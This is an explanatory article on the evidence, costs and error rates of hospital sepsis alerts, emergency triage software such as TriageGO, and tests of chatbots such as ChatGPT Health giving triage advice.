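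Patients may not gain much from a better SEP-1 score. A 2025 study found no association between compliance and lower mortality after accounting for how complex patients' illnesses were, according to Becker's Clinical Quality & Infection Control. The American Hospital Association called the measure well-intentioned but flawed in a 2023 letter to CMS, which Brooks quotes.

Under CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), Medicare will count readmissions after sepsis toward hospital penalties from fiscal year 2030. This gives hospitals a stronger reason to treat sepsis well, but it could also reward them for labeling more mild cases as sepsis, since those patients are less likely to be readmitted. Medicare adjusts for how sick patients are, but this may not completely remove the advantage.

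### Who pays for the errors

False alarms take up nurses' and doctors' time. Michigan's 5,320 false alarms came over four months, or about 44 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take nurses more than seven hours a day in total, even if the software alerted only once per patient.

That could still be a good use of time. Among Michigan's sepsis patients, 7.2% died in the hospital, so about 58 of the 807 whom the model would have flagged might be expected to die. If an alert brought treatment forward by one hour for all 807, and each hour really reduces deaths by 4%, about two of those 58 would survive. The hospital would spend about 400 hours of staff time on false alarms for each life saved, which is a small amount by medical standards. But if the alert did not lead doctors to treat these patients sooner, as in the 2022 study, the hospital would spend the same time and save nobody. The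 case for the model depends more on whether staff respond in time than on whether its positive predictive value is 13% or 26%.

False alarms can harm patients when doctors prescribe treatment just in case. Needless antibiotics can cause allergic reactions and severe gut infections. They also help bacteria become resistant, which harms future patients. If one in ten of Michigan's false alarms led to a course of antibiotics, about 530 patients would have received them unnecessarily in four months. Dutta and colleagues consider overtreatment a real risk, but neither they nor Wong and colleagues counted how many patients it affected.

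The hospital usually absorbs the cost of extra cultures and drugs for admitted Medicare patients, but it can often bill for tests on emergency patients who go home. Missed cases mainly harm patients, who may lose a limb or die if treatment comes too late. Epic loses little from either kind of error, because it doesn't charge for the model and so has no fee to lose.

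## Early-warning systems with staff to screen the alerts

Kaiser Permanente, which both insures patients and runs hospitals, pays off-site nurses to check its software's alerts before ward staff hear about them. Its program in Northern California, the Advance Alert Monitor, is meant to identify patients who are about to deteriorate for any reason, including sepsis. Among patients who reached the alert threshold, the risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower at hospitals where the program was running.

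Kaiser did not assign patients at random, so the program may have caused only part of the reduction in deaths. The evidence for two sepsis systems, TREWS and COMPOSER, is weaker, but randomized trials of other alerts have also found fewer deaths. The main obstacle for other hospitals is probably the cost of keeping nurses on duty day and night. Kaiser spreads part of that cost over 21 hospitals.

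### Choosing a threshold to fit the workload

The Advance Alert Monitor estimates the chance that a ward patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. Kaiser's researchers built it from about 650,000 hospital stays using logistic regression, the method behind Epic's first sepsis model. It uses vital signs, laboratory results, past illnesses and time spent in the hospital. Its output corresponds to an actual probability, so Kaiser could choose the level of risk at which staff should act.

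Kaiser first tried the program in South San Francisco in 2013 and Sacramento in 2014. Clinicians and researchers agreed on a threshold of 8% before they switched it on. *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (Dummett, Adams and colleagues, 2016) reports that that threshold gave a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 98%. Staff would have to evaluate 10 to 12 patients to find one true case, which clinicians considered acceptable. *Piloting electronic medical record–based early detection of inpatient deterioration in community hospitals* (Escobar, Turk and colleagues, 2016) reports that the two hospitals averaged two and four alerts a day.

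A threshold of 8% implies that a missed deterioration is 11.5 times as bad as a needless evaluation. Most patients would probably set the ratio much higher, since a deterioration can be fatal and an evaluation may take an hour of staff time. But each extra alert takes a nurse away from someone else, and staff who receive too many may stop responding. Kaiser accepted many missed cases so that staff would act on the alerts they did receive.

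During the pilot, ward staff saw the scores in the EHR every six hours. Doctors and nurses then had to work out who should respond. One early alert concerned a patient who had just left intensive care, and the team realized it had no rule for which doctors were responsible. The form for recording a response went through more than 30 versions. Kaiser's plan for its other 19 hospitals therefore included money for fully staffed rapid-response teams, which assess patients who are getting worse.

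### Nurses between the software and the ward

For the wider rollout, Kaiser removed the scores from ward staff's screens and had the software recalculate them every hour. When a patient's score reaches the 8% threshold, a remote nurse reviews the chart and contacts the hospital's rapid-response nurse. That nurse examines the patient and calls the doctor, who may order treatment, move the patient to intensive care or discuss palliative care. The remote nurse later checks the chart to make sure somebody acted.

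The rapid-response nurse must act within three hours and does so more than 90% of the time, according to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a description by AHRQ, the federal agency for health care quality. These nurses have no regular patients, so they don't have to leave another patient to respond to an alert.

At the same 8% threshold, the new version produced one alert a day for every 35 patients and had a sensitivity of 49%. Hourly scoring may explain part of the improvement over the pilot, though Kaiser also updated the model over time.

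*What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) reports that the program handles about 16,000 alerts a year, or about 44 a day across 21 hospitals. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model would raise about that many false alarms a day at Michigan's medical center alone if set to 60% sensitivity. The tools predict different things, and Michigan's count includes emergency patients, but the difference in workload is still very large.

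### The rollout across 19 hospitals

Kaiser introduced the program at the 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. It chose the order of the first three at random and scheduled the rest around geography and the availability of training teams. Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, calculated scores from old records for patients at hospitals that had not yet started the program, so they could compare patients who triggered an alert with patients who would have triggered one.

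| Outcome | Program running | Program not yet running |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hospital stays that reached the threshold | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Died within 30 days of reaching it | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Went to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Average stay among survivors | 6.5 days | 7.2 days |

After adjusting for illness, age, hospital and trends over time, the researchers estimated a relative risk of death of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Patients who never reached the threshold died at about the same rate with or without the program, so the extra attention to flagged patients does not seem to have harmed the others.

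The researchers estimate that the program prevented 3.0 deaths per 1,000 eligible hospital stays, with a range of 1.2 to 4.8. At 153,000 stays a year, that is about 460 deaths, fewer than the 520 they report.

Before adjustment, mortality fell at all 19 hospitals, so one or two unusual hospitals are unlikely to have produced the result. But among patients who reached the threshold, mortality fell from about 22% to 17% at the first three hospitals and from about 20% to 11% at the last six, where the program ran for less than four months. Earlier warnings are unlikely to have nearly halved deaths so quickly, which gives some reason to doubt the result.

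Part of the explanation may be that follow-up appears to have ended with the study in February 2019, and the main analysis counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors. This would have understated deaths at the newest sites. It probably had little effect on the overall result, because a separate survival analysis that allowed for incomplete follow-up found almost the same benefit.

A bigger weakness is that nobody knows what the staff did differently. The researchers found no clinically significant changes in treatments, vital-sign checks or patients' instructions about resuscitation. Patients were less likely to die without having been referred to palliative care, but a referral would not normally prevent a death. Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that a broader change in Kaiser's culture, rather than the alerts, may have improved survival.

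### How many nurse hours each true case takes

Kaiser found that each hospital needed the equivalent of 4.2 full-time rapid-response nurses, according to AHRQ. At 40 hours a week each, that is enough to keep one nurse on duty around the clock, for 8,760 hours a year. The average hospital has about 760 alerts a year, so it pays for 11.5 hours of nurse time per alert. If staff must evaluate 11 patients to find one true case, as in the pilot, the hospital pays for about 126 hours per true case.

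Most of those hours go to other work. Rapid-response nurses also attend cardiac arrests, help with strokes and check on patients who have recently left intensive care. If each alert takes 20 minutes of a remote nurse's time, 40 minutes of a rapid-response nurse's and 15 minutes of a doctor's, the direct work comes to about 14 hours per true case.

Even the full cost looks reasonable if the program saves lives. Suppose Kaiser keeps two remote nurses on duty at all times and each costs $100 an hour, including benefits. Nursing for the 19 hospitals would take 184,000 hours and cost about $18 million a year. If the program prevents 460 deaths, that is $40,000 per death prevented. If it caused only a tenth of the apparent benefit, the cost would be about $400,000 per death prevented, which many health systems would still consider worthwhile.

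### Why Kaiser had reason to pay

Kaiser receives a fixed sum for each member (capitation), so it can't bill anyone extra for the tests or intensive care that follow a false alarm. It also pays for much of the care that results from a missed case, including a longer stay, a readmission and later rehabilitation, as long as the patient remains a member. Kaiser saves money when it prevents an intensive-care stay, while a hospital paid for each service might lose revenue.

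The shorter stays alone might cover the nurses' wages. About 12,300 hospital stays a year reached the alert threshold, and the average stay was 0.7 days shorter with the program, counting patients who died. That would free about 8,600 days a year, so Kaiser would break even if each day were worth about $2,100. However, the 0.7-day difference is unadjusted, and an empty bed saves less than its average cost unless the hospital fills it or reduces staff.

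The patient, rather than Kaiser, suffers the worst harm from a missed case, which is death. A member who dies quickly may cost Kaiser's health plan less than one who survives with a chronic illness. Kaiser's hospitals also treat many patients who belong to other plans, and those insurers cover their later care. Kaiser therefore has a stronger financial reason to prevent long, expensive stays than to prevent deaths, though early treatment may do both.

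The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation paid for the two-hospital pilot, but Kaiser paid for the rest of the rollout itself. This suggests its managers expected the program to be worth the money.

### TREWS and prompt confirmation

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) warns of sepsis and prompts a clinician to confirm or dismiss each alert. Researchers followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the software had flagged at five hospitals. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Among patients the software marked as high-risk, the reduction was 4.5 points, according to Medical Xpress (2022).

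TREWS flagged every patient in the study, so these figures compare patients whose alerts got a fast response with those whose alerts got a slow response or none. They do not compare patients who had TREWS with patients who did not.

Prompt confirmation may simply be a sign of a well-staffed shift. Suppose the alerts have no effect on mortality, and half the patients arrive on calm shifts, where 12% die and clinicians confirm 90% of alerts promptly. The other half arrive on busy shifts, where 18% die and clinicians confirm 40% promptly. Mortality would be 13.8% among patients with prompt confirmation and 17.1% among the rest, the same 3.3-point difference the study found.

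Obvious cases could have a similar effect. A doctor can quickly confirm sepsis in a patient with fever and a clear infection and start the right antibiotic, while a patient with vague symptoms may wait longer and do worse with or without an alert. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if clinicians respond fastest to the patients closest to death. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but medical records contain little about how busy a doctor was or how obvious a case looked at the bedside.

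Several of the researchers also had financial ties to Bayesian Health, a company that sells clinical AI. The study is good evidence that quick responses accompany better outcomes, but it is little help in estimating how many patients would have died without the software.

### COMPOSER at UC San Diego

COMPOSER sends its sepsis alerts to emergency nurses, who decide whether to call a doctor. The University of California San Diego installed it in two emergency departments in December 2022. When a patient is unlike those in its training data, the software labels the case indeterminate and sends no alert. Its developers had earlier reported that this cut false alarms by 75%.

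Each nurse received an average of only 1.65 alerts per month. In more than half of cases, nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately, and they closed about 6% of alerts without responding. The hospitals sent the alerts to nurses because nurses open patients' charts often, whereas an emergency doctor with 15 to 20 patients might not see an alert in time. Unlike Kaiser, the hospitals hired no separate team to screen the alerts.

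In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024), Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before the launch of the prediction model, COMPOSER, with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. They estimated that mortality after the launch was 17% lower than it would have been without the model, which meant about 22 more survivors in five months.

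Mortality fell 0.8 percentage points, from 10.3% before the launch to 9.5% after it. The researchers' statistical model predicted that it would otherwise have risen to 11.4%, so the estimated reduction is 1.9 points, and more than half of it depends on that forecast. The forecast may be right, since the period after the launch included most of a winter, but the study had no comparison emergency department to check it against.

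The hospitals also identified more sepsis patients after the launch, 7.9 a day compared with 7.2, so milder cases may account for some of the fall in mortality. Patients before and after the launch had similar severity scores when they developed sepsis, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Treatment improved only slightly. The share of patients who received antibiotics on time rose from 82.8% to 84.6%, or about 21 more patients if the measure covered all 1,152. Timely antibiotics would have had to save nearly all of them to explain 22 fewer deaths. Other care also improved, including fluids for patients in shock, but a 17% reduction still seems large for these changes. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

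Boussina and colleagues did not measure what happened to flagged patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so their study gives no estimate of needless antibiotic use or the cost of false alarms.

### Pooled results and randomized trials

Pooling studies gives a more precise estimate but doesn't remove any bias they share. In *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024), Kim, Ko and colleagues pooled 18 studies and found a relative risk of death of 0.81 with sepsis alerts (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). Half of those studies used non-electronic alerts, such as announcements within the department. Only one of the 22 studies in the full review was a randomized trial, and most of the others compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts.

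That one trial was MetroHealth's test of the first Epic model, in which patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner. They also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026). With 598 patients, the trial was too small to measure a modest effect on deaths. Treatment was also faster with alerts in a randomized trial in Thailand, where 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60% without alerts, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025).

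The strongest evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives comes from a stepped-wedge trial in five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Researchers randomly chose when each of 45 wards would switch from silent to visible alerts, with five more wards switching every two months. The trial covered 60,055 patients, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). After adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts were about 15% less likely to die in the hospital within 90 days.

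The Saudi software was much simpler than TREWS or COMPOSER. It raised an alert when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. The alert went to the nurse and the doctor, and the hospitals expected them to acknowledge it, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The hospitals got this result without a remote team, so paid screeners may not be essential if staff know how to respond.

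The trial also found possible harms. Patients on wards with visible alerts had more *C. difficile* gut infections, which antibiotics can cause, and more of them started dialysis. The rollout overlapped with the Covid-19 pandemic, which changed the patients and their care. Random timing and statistical adjustment reduce this problem but can't remove it.

A major US trial published in 2025 tested an early-warning system that Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and colleagues built from nurses' records. The system's score rises when nurses check a patient more often than usual or record other signs of concern. The researchers randomly assigned hospital units to use the system or not. Patients in units that used it had about a third lower risk of death and shorter stays, but about a quarter more unplanned transfers to intensive care.

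The extra transfers could mean that staff rescued patients sooner, but they would cost a hospital money if it is paid a fixed amount per case. The fall in deaths is surprisingly large, so another trial should test it before hospitals count on it. But in an older randomized trial cited by Escobar and colleagues, alerts sent to a rapid-response team shortened stays without changing deaths or admissions to intensive care.

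### Could a small hospital afford it?

A small rural hospital would have few alerts but would still need somebody available at night to answer them. The table compares an average Kaiser hospital with a hospital with 15 ward patients on a typical day. The comparison uses Kaiser's alert rate and 11 evaluations per true case.

| Measure | Average Kaiser hospital | Small hospital |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts per year | 762 | 156 |
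| True cases found per year | 69 | 14 |
| Hours for one rapid-response nurse on duty at all times | 8,760 | 8,760 |
| Nurse hours per true case | 126 | about 620 |

At $100 an hour, the small hospital would spend $876,000 a year on a nurse who answered about three alerts a week. Few small hospitals could justify that, and Escobar and colleagues themselves warn that Kaiser's approach may not be feasible for many hospitals.

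Sharing the remote nurses would cost much less. A hundred hospitals of this size would produce about 43 alerts a day in total, roughly as many as Kaiser's 21 hospitals. Keeping two remote nurses on duty at all times would cost each hospital about $17,500 a year. At each hospital, a nurse already working on the ward or in the emergency department could examine the patients, which would take about two hours a week at 40 minutes per alert. Medicare pays critical access hospitals based on their costs, so it would cover part of the expense.

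Nobody has shown that this cheaper version saves lives. Kaiser's rapid-response nurses were free to respond because they had no patients of their own, while a rural nurse might be the only one on the ward. A rural hospital may also have no intensive care unit. A 12-hour warning could then be especially useful because it would give staff time to arrange an ambulance to a larger hospital, provided that hospital had a free bed.

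The software is probably a smaller obstacle. Kaiser's equations are not proprietary, and *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that Duke University's Sepsis Watch model remained accurate in a community health system's emergency departments, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.96 across four sites. Still, Kaiser's programmers needed seven months of substantial debugging during the pilot, sometimes because alerts stopped without warning over a weekend. A small hospital would have to pay a vendor or a larger health system for that support.

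## Sorting patients on arrival at the emergency department

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency. When people arrive at an emergency department faster than doctors can see them, a nurse spends a few minutes with each one and decides who goes in first. If the nurse overrates a patient's urgency (over-triage, the false positive), the people behind that patient wait longer. If the nurse underrates it (under-triage, the false negative), someone with a stroke may be left in the waiting room. Unlike the inpatients whom Kaiser's alerts protect, an under-triaged patient may not have a bed or a nurse.

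In Kaiser's emergency departments, nurses chose the wrong triage level in about a third of visits, mostly by over-triage, which means rating patients as more urgent than they were. TriageGO, a program that suggests a level to the nurse, seems to have reduced both over-triage and under-triage in its main US evaluation, but that study had no control group and didn't follow patients after they left the emergency department. Many people now also ask chatbots whether they need to go to the hospital. A widely reported test found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged half of emergencies, though that figure comes from only two illnesses.

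### The Emergency Severity Index

More than 70% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale that dates from 1998 (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*). Level 1 is for patients who need lifesaving treatment immediately, and level 2 is for those at too high a risk to wait. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resources the visit will take. Blood tests, X-rays, CT scans and intravenous fluids each count as one resource, but pills, crutches and simple wound care don't. Patients who will probably need two or more resources go to level 3, those who will need one to level 4, and those who will need none to level 5. A sprained ankle that needs an X-ray is a level 4, and a sore throat that needs only a prescription is a level 5.

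The top two triage levels reflect how much danger a patient is in, while the bottom three mostly reflect how much work the patient's care will take. Many departments send level 4 and 5 patients to a separate fast track, where staff can treat them quickly without a bed. Level 3 patients usually wait longest.

A triage level sets a patient's place in line, so its effect depends on the levels other patients receive. If a nurse put every patient at level 2, none of them would gain any priority. Over-triage and under-triage both do more harm as the waiting room fills. In an empty department, neither would matter much, because a doctor could see even an under-triaged patient right away.

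### One visit in three at the wrong level

Sax and colleagues examined 5,315,176 adult visits to Kaiser's 21 emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. They compared the triage level the nurse assigned with the care the patient later received. For example, a level 3 patient was under-triaged if they needed a ventilator and over-triaged if they used fewer than two resources. The researchers also singled out the larger errors. The last column of the table shows their totals as a daily average for one department.

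| Visits | Share | Per department per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| All adult visits | 100% | 139 |
| Over-triaged | 28.9% | 40 |
| Over-triaged by a wide margin (level 2 or 3, but used no resources) | 7.0% | 10 |
| Under-triaged | 3.3% | 5 |
| Under-triaged by a wide margin (mostly level 3 or 4, but needed critical treatment) | 1.1% | 1 or 2 |

Nurses placed 65.9% of critically ill patients in level 1 or 2 (the sensitivity) and kept 83.4% of the others out of those levels (the specificity). About 3% of patients were critically ill, so these rates imply that only about one in nine patients in the top two levels needed critical treatment. This can still be reasonable triage, because a patient with crushing chest pain belongs near the front of the line even if the tests come back normal.

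The study measures nurses' decisions against information they didn't have, so it would have counted some errors even if triage had been perfect. But under-triage rates varied threefold between hospitals, which suggests that many errors were avoidable. About 12,000 visits were identified as under-triaged because the patient received concentrated dextrose, which doctors give for dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of those patients were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, drugs that can cause low blood sugar. A simple flag for those drugs in the medical record might have helped nurses avoid some of these errors.

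Black patients were under-triaged in 4.0% of visits and White patients in 3.1%. After adjusting for age, illness, vital signs and hospital, the researchers estimated that Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk than White patients, and Black men a 41% higher risk than White women. The risk of under-triage was 37% higher for patients recently in intensive care, 30% higher for those taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, and 22% higher for those with many chronic illnesses. Patients aged 80 or over had a 34% lower risk than those under 30, perhaps because nurses expect older people to be seriously ill.

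These gaps could be larger than they look, because the researchers identified under-triage by the treatment that followed. If a nurse underrated a patient and the doctor then undertreated that patient, the case would count as correctly triaged. The researchers didn't measure how much harm the errors did. They studied version 4 of the index. Version 5, released in 2023, adds guidance on bias and on recognizing the most urgent patients.

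### How TriageGO suggests a level

TriageGO uses what the nurse already records on arrival: age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, active medical problems and whether the patient came by ambulance. From these it estimates the patient's chances of dying in the hospital or going to intensive care, of having emergency surgery (an operation within 12 hours of the decision to admit or discharge the patient), and of being admitted to the hospital (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, 2026).

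If either of the first two probabilities is above a set threshold, the program suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the chance of admission to choose among levels 3, 4 and 5. The suggestion appears within seconds, with a short explanation of which facts raised or lowered the patient's risk. The nurse can accept the suggestion or choose another level.

Like Mullainathan and Obermeyer's program, TriageGO learns from what happened to earlier patients at the same hospital rather than from staff's past judgments. It could still reproduce doctors' habits, because admission and intensive care are partly doctors' decisions.

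### The evaluation at three emergency departments

Researchers at Yale and Johns Hopkins evaluated TriageGO at three emergency departments in one northeastern US health system. They compared the 180 days before each department adopted the program with the 180 days after. The departments started at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The table combines figures from Levin and colleagues, who later used the same data to study the hospitals' finances.

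| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Left before staff decided to admit or discharge them | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Median length of visit | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |
| Average hospital revenue per visit | $1,698 | $1,722 |

The biggest change was a shift from level 3 to the fast-track levels, 4 and 5. A change in the patients may explain some of it. But even if all 7,840 extra visits had been for minor complaints, the share in the fast-track levels would have risen only to about 30%, so nurses must also have been rating similar patients differently.

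*What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report on the evaluation, reports that nurses put a smaller share of patients in the top two levels but correctly identified more of those who later died or needed intensive care. If the mix of patients stayed roughly the same, the nurses were ranking patients more accurately rather than just using a different threshold. Chest pain became more common among patients in the low levels, which fits Mullainathan and Obermeyer's finding that doctors give that symptom too much weight.

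Visits became 19 minutes shorter, and the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of that to the program after adjusting for other differences. According to the news report, the sickest patients benefited much more, leaving for critical care over two hours sooner. Seasonal changes may have affected these comparisons, and at least one department's "before" period fell during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Nurses recorded whether they agreed with each suggestion, and the researchers compared those who usually agreed with those who often didn't. A nurse who always agreed would perform exactly as well as the software. The nurses who usually agreed did better than that, so their overrides must have corrected more mistakes than they added. Those who often disagreed did worse than the software, so their overrides had the opposite effect. Persuading the second group to agree more often might not make them as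 good as the first, because, as the researchers point out, the high-agreement nurses may simply have had better judgment, including about when to override the software.

The study ended when patients left the emergency department, so it can't show whether better triage saved lives.

### What the hospital gains

A hospital with a crowded emergency department has a financial reason to want faster triage. Most of the department's costs are fixed, so each additional patient it can fit in is profitable. Levin and colleagues found that revenue at the three departments rose from $138.3 million to $153.7 million as completed visits rose by 9.6%.

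The hospitals' costs are estimates from two models, not direct measurements. If the extra patients needed mainly supplies, drugs and a little labor, costs rose by $2.9 million and the hospitals kept $12.6 million. If each extra patient cost as much as the average one, costs rose by $14.5 million and the hospitals kept only $0.9 million. For a crowded department that became 5% faster, the software's break-even price would be $66.02 per visit under the first model and $4.69 under the second. A department with no unmet demand could save only on overtime and temporary staff, and its break-even price would be about $8.

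The first model is probably closer to how a hospital's managers think. It is harder to tell whether TriageGO brought in the extra patients at all. Visits that are 5% shorter make room for about 5% more patients, which is only around half of the increase. Triage software also has little influence over how many patients arrive. Emergency visits fell nationally at the start of the pandemic, so a recovery in demand could account for much of the rest of the increase.

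Faster triage might raise revenue by keeping patients from giving up and going home, but that effect was small here. If patients had kept leaving at the earlier rate, about 137 more would have left in the six months after adoption. At $1,722 a visit, keeping them was worth about $236,000, or less than 2% of the increase in revenue. A hospital where 10% of patients walk out might gain much more, but this study doesn't show how much.

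Danaher, whose subsidiary Radiometer sells TriageGO, funded the financial study, and two of the study's researchers are entitled to royalties from the software. The researchers published their model so that hospitals can enter their own figures, which makes the assumptions easy to check. Any extra revenue is also an added cost to insurers and patients, unless those patients would otherwise have gone to another hospital.

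There is only thin evidence that billing levels give hospitals a reason to prefer over-triage. Hospitals bill emergency visits on a separate scale that reflects the care they provide, so a more urgent triage level doesn't raise the bill by itself. It could do so indirectly if a doctor who sees "level 2" on the chart orders more tests. Sax and colleagues think poor triage may influence doctors' use of tests, but they didn't measure this. At the TriageGO hospitals, average revenue per visit rose slightly even as nurses moved many patients to less urgent levels, so hospitals may not lose income by triaging more accurately.

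### Language models and emergency records

A language model can read a nurse's free-text notes, which may contain clues that a program like TriageGO misses. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, physicians assigned a triage level to each of about 1,500 children, and researchers compared it with the levels chosen by nurses and two language models. ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians for 76.1% of the children, nurses for 53.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. The two models' results are so far apart that it makes little sense to ask whether "AI" is better than nurses at triage. Comparing triage levels with a physician's judgment is also a weaker test than comparing them with what later happened to the child.

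In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini the notes of two children at a time and asked which child was more urgent. Across 228,104 visits, it chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. It did better when the two children differed more in urgency. Like an AUROC, the 73% measures only ranking, so it doesn't give separate rates of over-triage and under-triage.

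An average can hide the most dangerous errors. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) used 10,030 cases to test two AI tools that question patients directly. Under-triage was concentrated among patients who belonged in level 1, the most urgent. One tool usually placed those it underrated in level 2, but the other assigned 45.1% of all level 1 patients to level 3 or a less urgent level. In a written case of meningitis, the second tool asked about a stiff neck, a classic sign of the disease, in only 2 of 20 attempts and rated the patient level 3. A nurse would usually notice how ill such a patient looked, but a tool that depends on questions can miss signs it doesn't ask about.

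Software can also leave doubtful cases for further assessment. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models that give a probability for each triage category. The best ones placed 72.1% of 233 invented cases in the right category, too few to replace existing triage software. But when Bontrup allowed a 5% error rate, the best model could classify about half of users early as having an emergency or not, and the other half would continue with the full set of questions.

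### ChatGPT Health and the two emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give health advice to the public, including how urgently to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it within days of the launch. The researchers wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend who thought the symptoms were nothing serious. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department. It ran on a version of GPT-5-mini, according to the study's supplement.

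The tool under-triaged patients in 33 of 64 responses about emergencies (51.6%), advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged patients in 83 of 128 responses about people who could safely stay home (64.8%), mostly by suggesting a routine appointment. It sent none of those patients to the emergency department, so its false alarms would mainly have burdened doctors' offices.

The 64 emergency responses were about two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triage errors. ChatGPT Health made none in another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a torn aorta. Combining all six illnesses would have given an under-triage rate of 17%. The study shows that ChatGPT Health could miss an emergency that was still developing, but not how often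 that happens to real users, who don't bring these illnesses in equal numbers.

Its handling of suicide risk was also inconsistent. When a patient described thoughts of taking pills, a banner with a crisis hotline appeared in all 16 responses, but it appeared in none of 16 when the patient's description also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger. Users could not have relied on a chatbot's confidence to spot such mistakes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 psychiatric emergencies and reported high confidence every time.

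### Newer models and the form of the answer

Researchers have since tested several newer models, though mostly outside ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 descriptions, without the 16 variations, to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original instructions, 17% of the six models' responses to the four emergency descriptions under-triaged the patient. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the same four (25%), so the fair comparison is with 25%, not 51.6%.

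Under-triage of the emergencies rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the descriptions in a patient's own words and let the models answer in prose, compared with 21% when they used the rewritten descriptions but asked for a single letter. In prose, the models often gave conditional advice, such as to check blood sugar now, see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high. Two AI judges had to fit each answer into one of four categories, and they scored such advice as a visit within 24 to 48 hours.

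Conditional advice may be sensible if the patient can check and report back. A physician who reviewed 23 of the prose answers rated 20 as safe, and disagreed that the asthma case clearly required the emergency department. But a patient who has no glucose meter, or who stops reading after "see a doctor today", may not get to the hospital in time. A test with only one message can't show how the conversation would have ended.

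*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested even newer models, scoring 150 responses per model to patients' questions about breathing problems. The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones. Its last column covers emergencies in the first two rows and high-risk questions in the others.

| Model | Over-triage | Under-triage | Under-triage of the most urgent cases |
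|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT Health (GPT-5-mini) | 24.8% | 9.0% | 51.6% |
| Six models from Fraile Navarro and colleagues, prose answers | 11.8% | 9.5% | 50.0% |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 5.3% | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.7% | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 7.3% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

ChatGPT-5.5 has the lowest rates, but the models didn't all answer the same questions, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from better models. The first row also counts only cases with a single right answer, while the second includes many where the researchers accepted two. The last three models answered the same questions, so their under-triage rates can be compared more fairly. Even the best of them underrated 4 of 50 high-risk responses.

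OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant, which became the default for free users, does about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health tests (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). The January results are therefore a poor guide to what free users get now. OpenAI's own tests don't replace a new independent test of ChatGPT Health with a wider range of emergencies.

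### When the adviser is a company

A hospital that over-triages its patients has to deal with the crowding in its own waiting room, but a chatbot company doesn't have to deal with the crowding its product causes. When a chatbot sends a healthy person to the emergency department, that person loses an evening and may owe part of the bill, the insurer pays the rest, and other patients wait longer.

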